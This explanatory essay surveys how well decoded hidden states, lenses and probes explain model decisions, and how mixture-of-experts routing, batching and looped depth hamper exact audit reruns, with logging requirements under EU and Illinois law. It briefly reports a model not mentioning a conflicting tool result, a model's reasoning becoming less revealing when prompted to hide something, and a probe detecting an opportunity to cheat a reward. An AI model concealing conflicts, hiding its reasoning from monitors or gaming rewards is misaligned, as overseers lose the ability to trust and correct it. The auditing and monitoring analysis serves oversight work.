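Descriptions of a model's internal states can be false even when the states are rebuilt accurately. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on Qwen2.5-7B in which one decoder started with deliberately implausible descriptions, such as one that called a baking recipe a text about dogs. After training, this decoder rebuilt the states nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

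Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt states only slightly less accurate, so the information was mostly in the meaning and not in the exact wording. Some of the descriptions' claims about the text the model had read were false. Claims about the text's general subject were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers advise readers to look for themes rather than trust single claims.

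Researchers can test a text description of a model's hidden state by editing the description and using the change to alter that state. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the text to vectors, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, this produced the expected rhyme, usually with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the hidden state outright with the vector from the edited description did not work. The description therefore identified something that influences the output, but editing it did not give precise control over the output.

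In the most useful case for explaining an answer, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct result was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, made with a separate method, supported this account.

Decoders have done less well on other causal questions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they ran the model again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge had to work this out from the decoder's description alone. The judge's scores stopped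 improving after the first fifth of the decoder's training, and an improved decoder didn't help.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that several methods that read hidden states, including these autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than someone who had only the transcript. If this holds more widely, better decoders won't show whether the square caused the error, because that depends partly on what the model would have done with a different prompt.

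Decoders are better at revealing inferences that a model hasn't stated. Qwen3-8B identified the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than from the essay itself. In a loan decision, a decoder might reveal that the model had inferred an applicant's religion from their name. This would be a good reason to test whether religion affected the decision, but not evidence that it did.

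The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues produces lists of words instead of sentences. It averages, over a thousand prompts, how small changes in a layer's hidden state affect the final states at the same and later positions. The resulting matrix $J_\ell$ translates a hidden state before the usual output step:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Vocabulary projection is the same calculation without $J_\ell$. The words this lens shows don't have to come next in the text. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. Swapping the lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby".

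Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens vectors capture and the rest. The captured part accounted for only about 6–7% of the representation's variance. When they swapped that part, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made a change of the same size to the rest. So most of what a model represents about a concept seems to have little influence on what it can report.

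The unreported part can still affect behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a story in the past tense without the word "past" appearing in the lens, though the word did appear when the question was about the time of the events. An explanation based on what a model is ready to say could therefore miss a property that the model is using.

There appear to be no tests of natural language autoencoders on looped models or published mixtures of experts. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers decoders for Llama 70B and Gemma 27B. Both models, like Qwen3-8B, run all their layers once for every token. Anthropic doesn't publish the architecture of its Claude models. The method should still work in a mixture of experts, because the experts' outputs are combined in one hidden state, but the description wouldn't show what each expert contributed. In a looped model, a decoder trained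 on states from the first loop might misread those from the third. The Jacobian lens has already had trouble with the loops of Ouro and Huginn.

### One loan query, answered twice

Suppose a bank uses a hybrid reasoning model. An applicant earns \$5,000 a month and pays \$2,050 (41%) of it towards debts. The application also mentions that she volunteers at a Hindu temple. With thinking turned off, the model writes "Reject". With thinking turned on, it calculates the 41%, writes that this is too high, and then writes "Reject". The table shows what each kind of explanation could contribute.

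| Explanation | After the direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | There is none. | It shows that the model calculated the ratio before deciding, but not that the ratio decided the case or that religion played no part. |
| Explanation asked for afterwards | It gives a reason that fits the application and the decision. It doesn't show that the reason was at work the first time. | It may repeat the earlier reasoning, which adds no independent evidence. |
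| Decoded hidden states | They may suggest that the model represented her religion or a high risk before it answered, but not that either caused the rejection. | They may also suggest that the model favoured rejection before it calculated the ratio. This would cast doubt on the written reason without disproving it. |

To find out whether the sentence about the temple mattered, the bank has to run the model many times with and without it, because the answers can vary. Suppose that over 500 runs of each version, removing the sentence raises the approval rate from 30% to 40% with thinking off, and from 30% to 31% with thinking on. The sentence then influenced the decisions made with thinking off, but there is no clear evidence that it influenced those made with thinking on.

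The bank can test the written reason too, by changing 41% to 21% in the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If the model approves the loan, the decision depended on what it had written. If the model still rejects it, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected that 21% doesn't match the application.

An applicant who is rejected by a bank's model with thinking off, then turns thinking on and asks again, will receive reasons for a new decision. Those reasons don't explain the first rejection, and if the bank uses a model router, a different model may have made the second decision.

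## Auditing a model whose computation varies

To explain the applicant's first rejection, an auditor would have to rerun the decision with the same model, mode and route. Standard serving software often makes this impossible. The auditor would also need to know how much of the model earlier tests covered, and whether the provider ran the model it claims to have run. Engineers can now rerun some open models exactly with little overhead. But an exact rerun is useful only if someone kept the right records, and no law discussed below clearly requires anyone to keep them.

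### Why the same prompt can take another route

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software chooses the order of additions partly based on batch size. A request's hidden states therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

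A rounding difference usually stays small in an ordinary model, but in a mixture of experts it can also replace one expert with another. Suppose a model runs the eight highest-scoring experts, and the experts in eighth and ninth place score 2.4001 and 2.4000. A rounding difference of 0.0002 can swap them, and later routers may then choose differently too. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) confirms that small, meaningless noise can change which experts are chosen, and that some layers are much more sensitive than others.

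In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then ran the same text through a second program with the same weights. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of the tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. This is a harsher test than a rerun in the same program, but an outside auditor may well have to use different software.

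Reruns in the same program vary too. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, also a mixture of experts, the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most probable token. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and 33 of 1,319 answers to GSM8K problems changed.

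Looped models also have the rounding problem. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), an immediate rerun of one such model gave identical numbers at only 30% of positions. A single piece of attention software caused the differences, and switching it off made the reruns identical.

### When other users take the places

Some mixtures of experts also limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sets the number of places per expert to

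$$c = \left\lfloor \gamma\,\frac{N k}{E} \right\rfloor$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $k$ the number of experts per token, $E$ the number of experts, and $\gamma$ a factor that allows for uneven demand. With eight tokens, one expert per token, two experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert has four places. If five tokens prefer the first expert, one of them loses its place.

The expert keeps the four tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a token from the loan application scores 0.70, and four tokens from other customers score 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. The application's token gets the last place. On the rerun, the application is the same and nothing is rounded differently, but the lowest of the other four scores is 0.72 instead of 0.60. The application's token is now fifth, so the expert doesn't process it. Depending on the design, the token either skips the layer's experts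 or goes to the second expert, which has a free place.

Such limits were common in older systems, mainly during training. *MegaBlocks* (2022) cites models whose experts needed room for 11 times the average number of tokens to avoid dropping any. Newer methods make routes depend on the batch to save time instead. According to *XShare* (2026), the tokens in a batch of 64 together use 95% of all experts, and the computer must load each one from memory. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loading by letting tokens use experts already loaded for other tokens. This made the expert layers of two Qwen3 models 39% and 15% faster, with no significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) goes further and caps the number of experts loaded for the whole batch.

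Average accuracy is the wrong measure for an auditor because the model's route to a particular decision depends on what other users ask at the same moment. Providers of closed models rarely disclose whether they limit capacity or use methods like these.

### What exact reruns cost

Software is *batch-invariant* if a request gets exactly the same numbers whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by fixing the order of additions, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the fix caused a slowdown of about 61.5%. Within weeks, SGLang had a deterministic mode with an average slowdown of 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The mode didn't yet support mixtures of experts, and its developers recommended it mainly for debugging.

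These averages understate the slowdown in some deployments. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs an exact rerun can cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, because the slower software then processes every request in the batch. On larger models spread over several chips, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

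Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast routines already give the same result whatever the batch, and the numbers change only because the software switches between routines. Detent fixes the few values that determine the switching and tunes them for the expected traffic. It works on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so the slowdown is no longer a good reason to run such models without making exact reruns possible. But the guarantee holds only while the tuned values stay the same, so an auditor needs a record of them. It also assumes that a request's output depends only on that request, which is false if each expert can process only a limited number of tokens.

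*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with batch-invariant software for both training and use, which its developers say adds minimal overhead. SGLang and vLLM are still not batch-invariant by default, so when they serve an open model, its computation on an input can vary with the rest of the batch unless the operator turns on a deterministic mode.

Even in those modes, a model can give the same text different scores depending on how it processes the text. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but an auditor will often feed the finished text through the model at once, which is much faster. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two methods give exactly the same scores for the next token. For Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in all 384 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B, the best of the four matched in 192, and two matched in only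 5. Qin and colleagues also built a system that matched in every test and formally proved much of its design, but they didn't test it on mixture-of-experts models. Most such mismatches are too small to change a word, but in a mixture of experts they could change which experts the model uses.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses it to reproduce the routes of Qwen3-30B-A3B exactly on any machine with the same configuration.

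If the provider recorded which experts the model used, an auditor can also reproduce the original route without reproducing the exact numbers. Ma and colleagues forced the second program to use the experts that the first had chosen, but let it recompute their weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' predictions fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they measured for a model without experts. Most of the extra disagreement therefore came from differences in the routes. Recording and reusing the routes slowed training by only 3.45%.

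### How many routes a test can cover

An auditor may also want to know whether earlier tests included the route behind the rejection. If a layer runs 8 of 128 experts, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{128}{8} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{12}$$

and over 48 layers there are about $10^{583}$ possible routes for a single token. Real inputs never come close to this number. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day for a million years would produce fewer than $10^{21}$ routes, even if no two were the same. The choices are also far from random. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* reports that a repeated word uses only a handful of experts, very diverse text uses almost all of them, and the requests of one user or subject area fall in between.

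Exact routes are too specific to be useful for measuring coverage, since a long query may never take the same one twice. Auditors have to group them, for example by whether a certain pair of experts ran in a certain layer. Suppose one such group occurs in 1 of 10,000 queries. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random queries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 queries. If there are 1,000 groups this rare, a test with 30,000 queries will still miss about 50 of them.

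Seeing a route once also reveals little about how the model behaves on it. If the model fails on a tenth of the queries that take the rare route, the auditor needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. An auditor who can read the router's scores could save most of this effort by searching for prompts that trigger rarely used experts.

The auditor can estimate the share of future queries that will fall into groups the test missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of groups that appeared exactly once by the number of test queries. If each query belongs to one group and 600 groups appeared once in 30,000 queries, about 2% of future queries will fall into a group that did not appear in the test. This works only if the test queries resemble the real ones, so an auditor who tests a model on exam questions will learn little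 about the routes that loan applications take.

### Tests at one setting don't cover the others

The operator sets the effort level and often the number of loops, while routes vary without anyone choosing them. A safety test at one setting is weak evidence about safety at another, because changing the setting changes the computation and can shift different properties in different directions.

An auditor who tested only Ouro's accuracy, only its refusals or only its monitorability would reach a different conclusion about extra loops in each case. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller version for six loops, its accuracy in predicting the prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%, and its confidence became less reliable. Yet Ouro's developers, whom they cite, found that the model's answers became safer with more loops, even beyond four. In the tests by Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang described earlier,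 eight loops made Ouro's reasoning less revealing on some tasks when it was prompted to hide something.

When a model has adjustable effort levels, testing it at the lowest setting can miss abilities that it has only when it reasons at length. Testing it at the highest setting can miss mistakes that the model makes at lower settings but catches in its written reasoning at the highest. It also doesn't show how well a monitor works when there is little reasoning to read.

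Developers report some results separately for different amounts of computation. Those who build looped models often report accuracy at several loop counts. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave separate results for harmful requests with and without extended thinking. Two sets of results were enough when thinking was either on or off, but newer models have several effort levels and sometimes a router that chooses which model responds.

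To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 of 1,000 queries, a tester needs about 3,000 queries without a failure. Testing every combination of five effort levels and two possible models at this standard takes about 30,000 queries, or 120,000 if the operator can also choose between four loop counts. A tester could use fewer queries by testing the extreme settings thoroughly and the others lightly, then restricting the product to the tested range. This assumes the model doesn't behave worst somewhere in the middle, which the light tests could only partly check.

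### Checking which model ran

Test results don't help the applicant if the provider used a different model from the one tested. An outsider can check for this without access to the provider's systems by statistically comparing the provider's answers with those of the tested model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sampled answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models and compared them with answers from the published weights. The answers differed significantly for 11 of the services. Those services may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly, so the difference doesn't necessarily indicate fraud.

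Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting subtle changes, such as when a provider serves a compressed version of the model or substitutes another model for only some queries. Token probabilities reveal more, but many services don't provide them.

In principle, the same method could detect a wrong loop count or effort level, because these also change the answers. It would need samples from the model at the declared setting, which anyone can produce if the model is open. If the model is closed, an outsider can only compare its current answers with earlier ones. They could detect a change this way, but not tell which version used the declared setting.

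Loop counts may be especially hard to check this way. In most of the looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the first loop determined most of the answer. If a provider ran two loops instead of four to save money, only a few words of the output might change, and the tester would need many samples to notice. Response times could help, but they also vary with server load.

A stronger check is to rerun a sample of recorded queries with the declared weights and settings. Without batch-invariant software, the auditor has to allow for differences that arise even when the provider ran the declared model. If two programs running the same model disagree on 10% of the expert choices, a mismatch of 11% doesn't prove that the provider changed the model, and a provider could hide a slightly altered model within that margin. If both sides use batch-invariant software with the same settings,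 any mismatch needs an explanation.

The sample can be fairly small. If 5% of a provider's records are false, an auditor who reruns 100 randomly chosen records has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one false one. The provider must commit to the records before it knows which the auditor will pick, for instance by depositing a *hash* of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.

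Rerunning the model requires its weights, which companies will show only to assessors they trust. Cai and colleagues discuss special hardware that can certify which program it ran, and a certified program would presumably include its loop count. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that employee interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough to verify declared depth. These methods may be adequate for a fact about a whole model, but they couldn't establish what happened in one query.

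### Whether a probe still works at another depth

A provider may tell the auditor that it monitors the model's hidden states while the model runs. Companies have begun to use linear probes in some products, but a probe that worked in testing may fail at a depth or on a route it wasn't trained for. There seems to be no published test of a probe at a loop count or on a route other than the one it was trained on.

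The nearest result comes from *When Depth Adds Nothing*, in which Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task where the input sometimes leaked how to get the reward. She trained a separate probe at every loop to detect when this happened, and every probe had an AUROC of 1.0. But probes on the input alone also scored 1.0, as did probes on the model before it had learned the task, and checking whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes had detected the opportunity to cheat, and the loops added no information. Fatima concludes that studies of this kind should always include a probe on the input for comparison.

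A linear probe trained at one depth may fail at others. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, using fixed weights, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. In Lam-Muir's looped model, later loops mostly changed the length of the hidden state. Suppose a state scores 0.8 after two loops, then doubles in length by the fourth without changing direction. Its score rises to 1.6, so a probe with a threshold of 1 now raises an alarm. Rescaling every state to the same length would fix this error, but not errors that occur because later loops store the information in a different direction.

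A probe's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on rare routes. Suppose 95% of the test examples use common experts, and the probe classifies 99% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still about 97%. An auditor should therefore ask for results by group of routes and by loop count, especially for the rare ones.

### A minimal audit record

*Loss of Oversight*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, examines how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the report. According to Taylor's summary, it advises developers to keep logs "sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning model behaviours" and to preserve reasoning and memory in text where possible.

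The report describes changes in architecture as one of the main threats to oversight. Current systems mostly store their memories as text, but future ones might store them as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. The experts disagreed on whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute says it expects that change, if it happens, to severely weaken current monitoring. The summary doesn't discuss expert routing, which threatens monitoring less but matters for reproducing a decision.

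The table lists what a record of the loan decision would need to contain. The sizes are for a query and answer totaling 2,000 tokens, on a model with 48 layers that each run 8 of 128 experts.

| Field | Why the auditor needs it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, including hidden instructions, full reasoning and tool results | to rerun the query | 8 kB |
| Hash of the weights | to identify the model | 32 bytes |
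| Software version, chip type and tuned values | to reproduce the rounding | 1 kB |
| Mode, effort level, sampling settings and random seed | to repeat the same kind of run | 100 bytes |
| Decision of the model router, and any fallback | to establish which model answered | 100 bytes |
| Loops or skipped layers for each token | to repeat the same depth | 2 kB |
| Experts that actually ran, for each token and layer | to repeat the same route | 672 kB |
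| Hash of any memory from earlier sessions, with a saved copy | to restore the starting state | 32 bytes plus the copy |
| Time-stamped hash of the whole record, held by a third party | to detect later changes | 32 bytes |

Expert identities take up nearly all the space in the record. Identifying one of 128 experts takes 7 bits, so the record needs 7 bytes per layer and 336 bytes per token. For Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts in each of 92 layers, it would need 1,840 bytes per token, or about 3.7 MB for the same query. The record has to cover the prompt as well as the answer, because the experts that process the prompt affect everything that follows.

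A service with a million such queries a day would store about 680 GB a day with the routes and 11 GB without them. Over six months, that comes to about 125 TB with the routes and 2 TB without. Even the larger figure is manageable for a big provider. But if the software is batch-invariant and there is no limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, the provider can leave the routes out, because the auditor can recompute them from the other fields. The auditor can also recompute loop counts and the vectors in latent reasoning. If the routes depend on the batch, the provider must record which experts ran, not which ones the router preferred.

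Keeping every loan application for months also creates a privacy risk. A provider could encrypt the text and store only the hashes unencrypted. The record would let the auditor rerun the decision with and without the sentence about the temple, though it wouldn't explain the decision on its own.

### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions with serious consequences that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The rejected applicant could ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't seem to require a list of experts, since that would hardly be clear or meaningful, and it doesn't mention depth. The mode could count as part of the system's role, for example if a router sent the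 application to a small model that answered without reasoning, but this reading isn't established.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Logging the model's version and mode serves this purpose well, but the Act doesn't mention experts, loops or hidden states. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the bank may already have deleted the log if an applicant complains after eight months.

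These logging duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, with an original start date of 2 August 2026, but it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

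The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering a model's architecture. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and Constantin writes that this makes reporting on monitorability a formal filing. The report should include a high-level description of the model's architecture and of the versions in use. A signatory would probably have to mention that a model is looped, but the code sets no measure of depth and doesn't call for routes to be reported. The applicant and the bank may never see the report, since it goes to the AI Office.

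An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits of AI developers. These audits examine a developer's safety practices, not individual decisions about customers. They would probably cover modes or depth only where the developer has made commitments about them, such as testing every effort level before release. They are unlikely to cover routes unless the developer claims it can reproduce its models' decisions.
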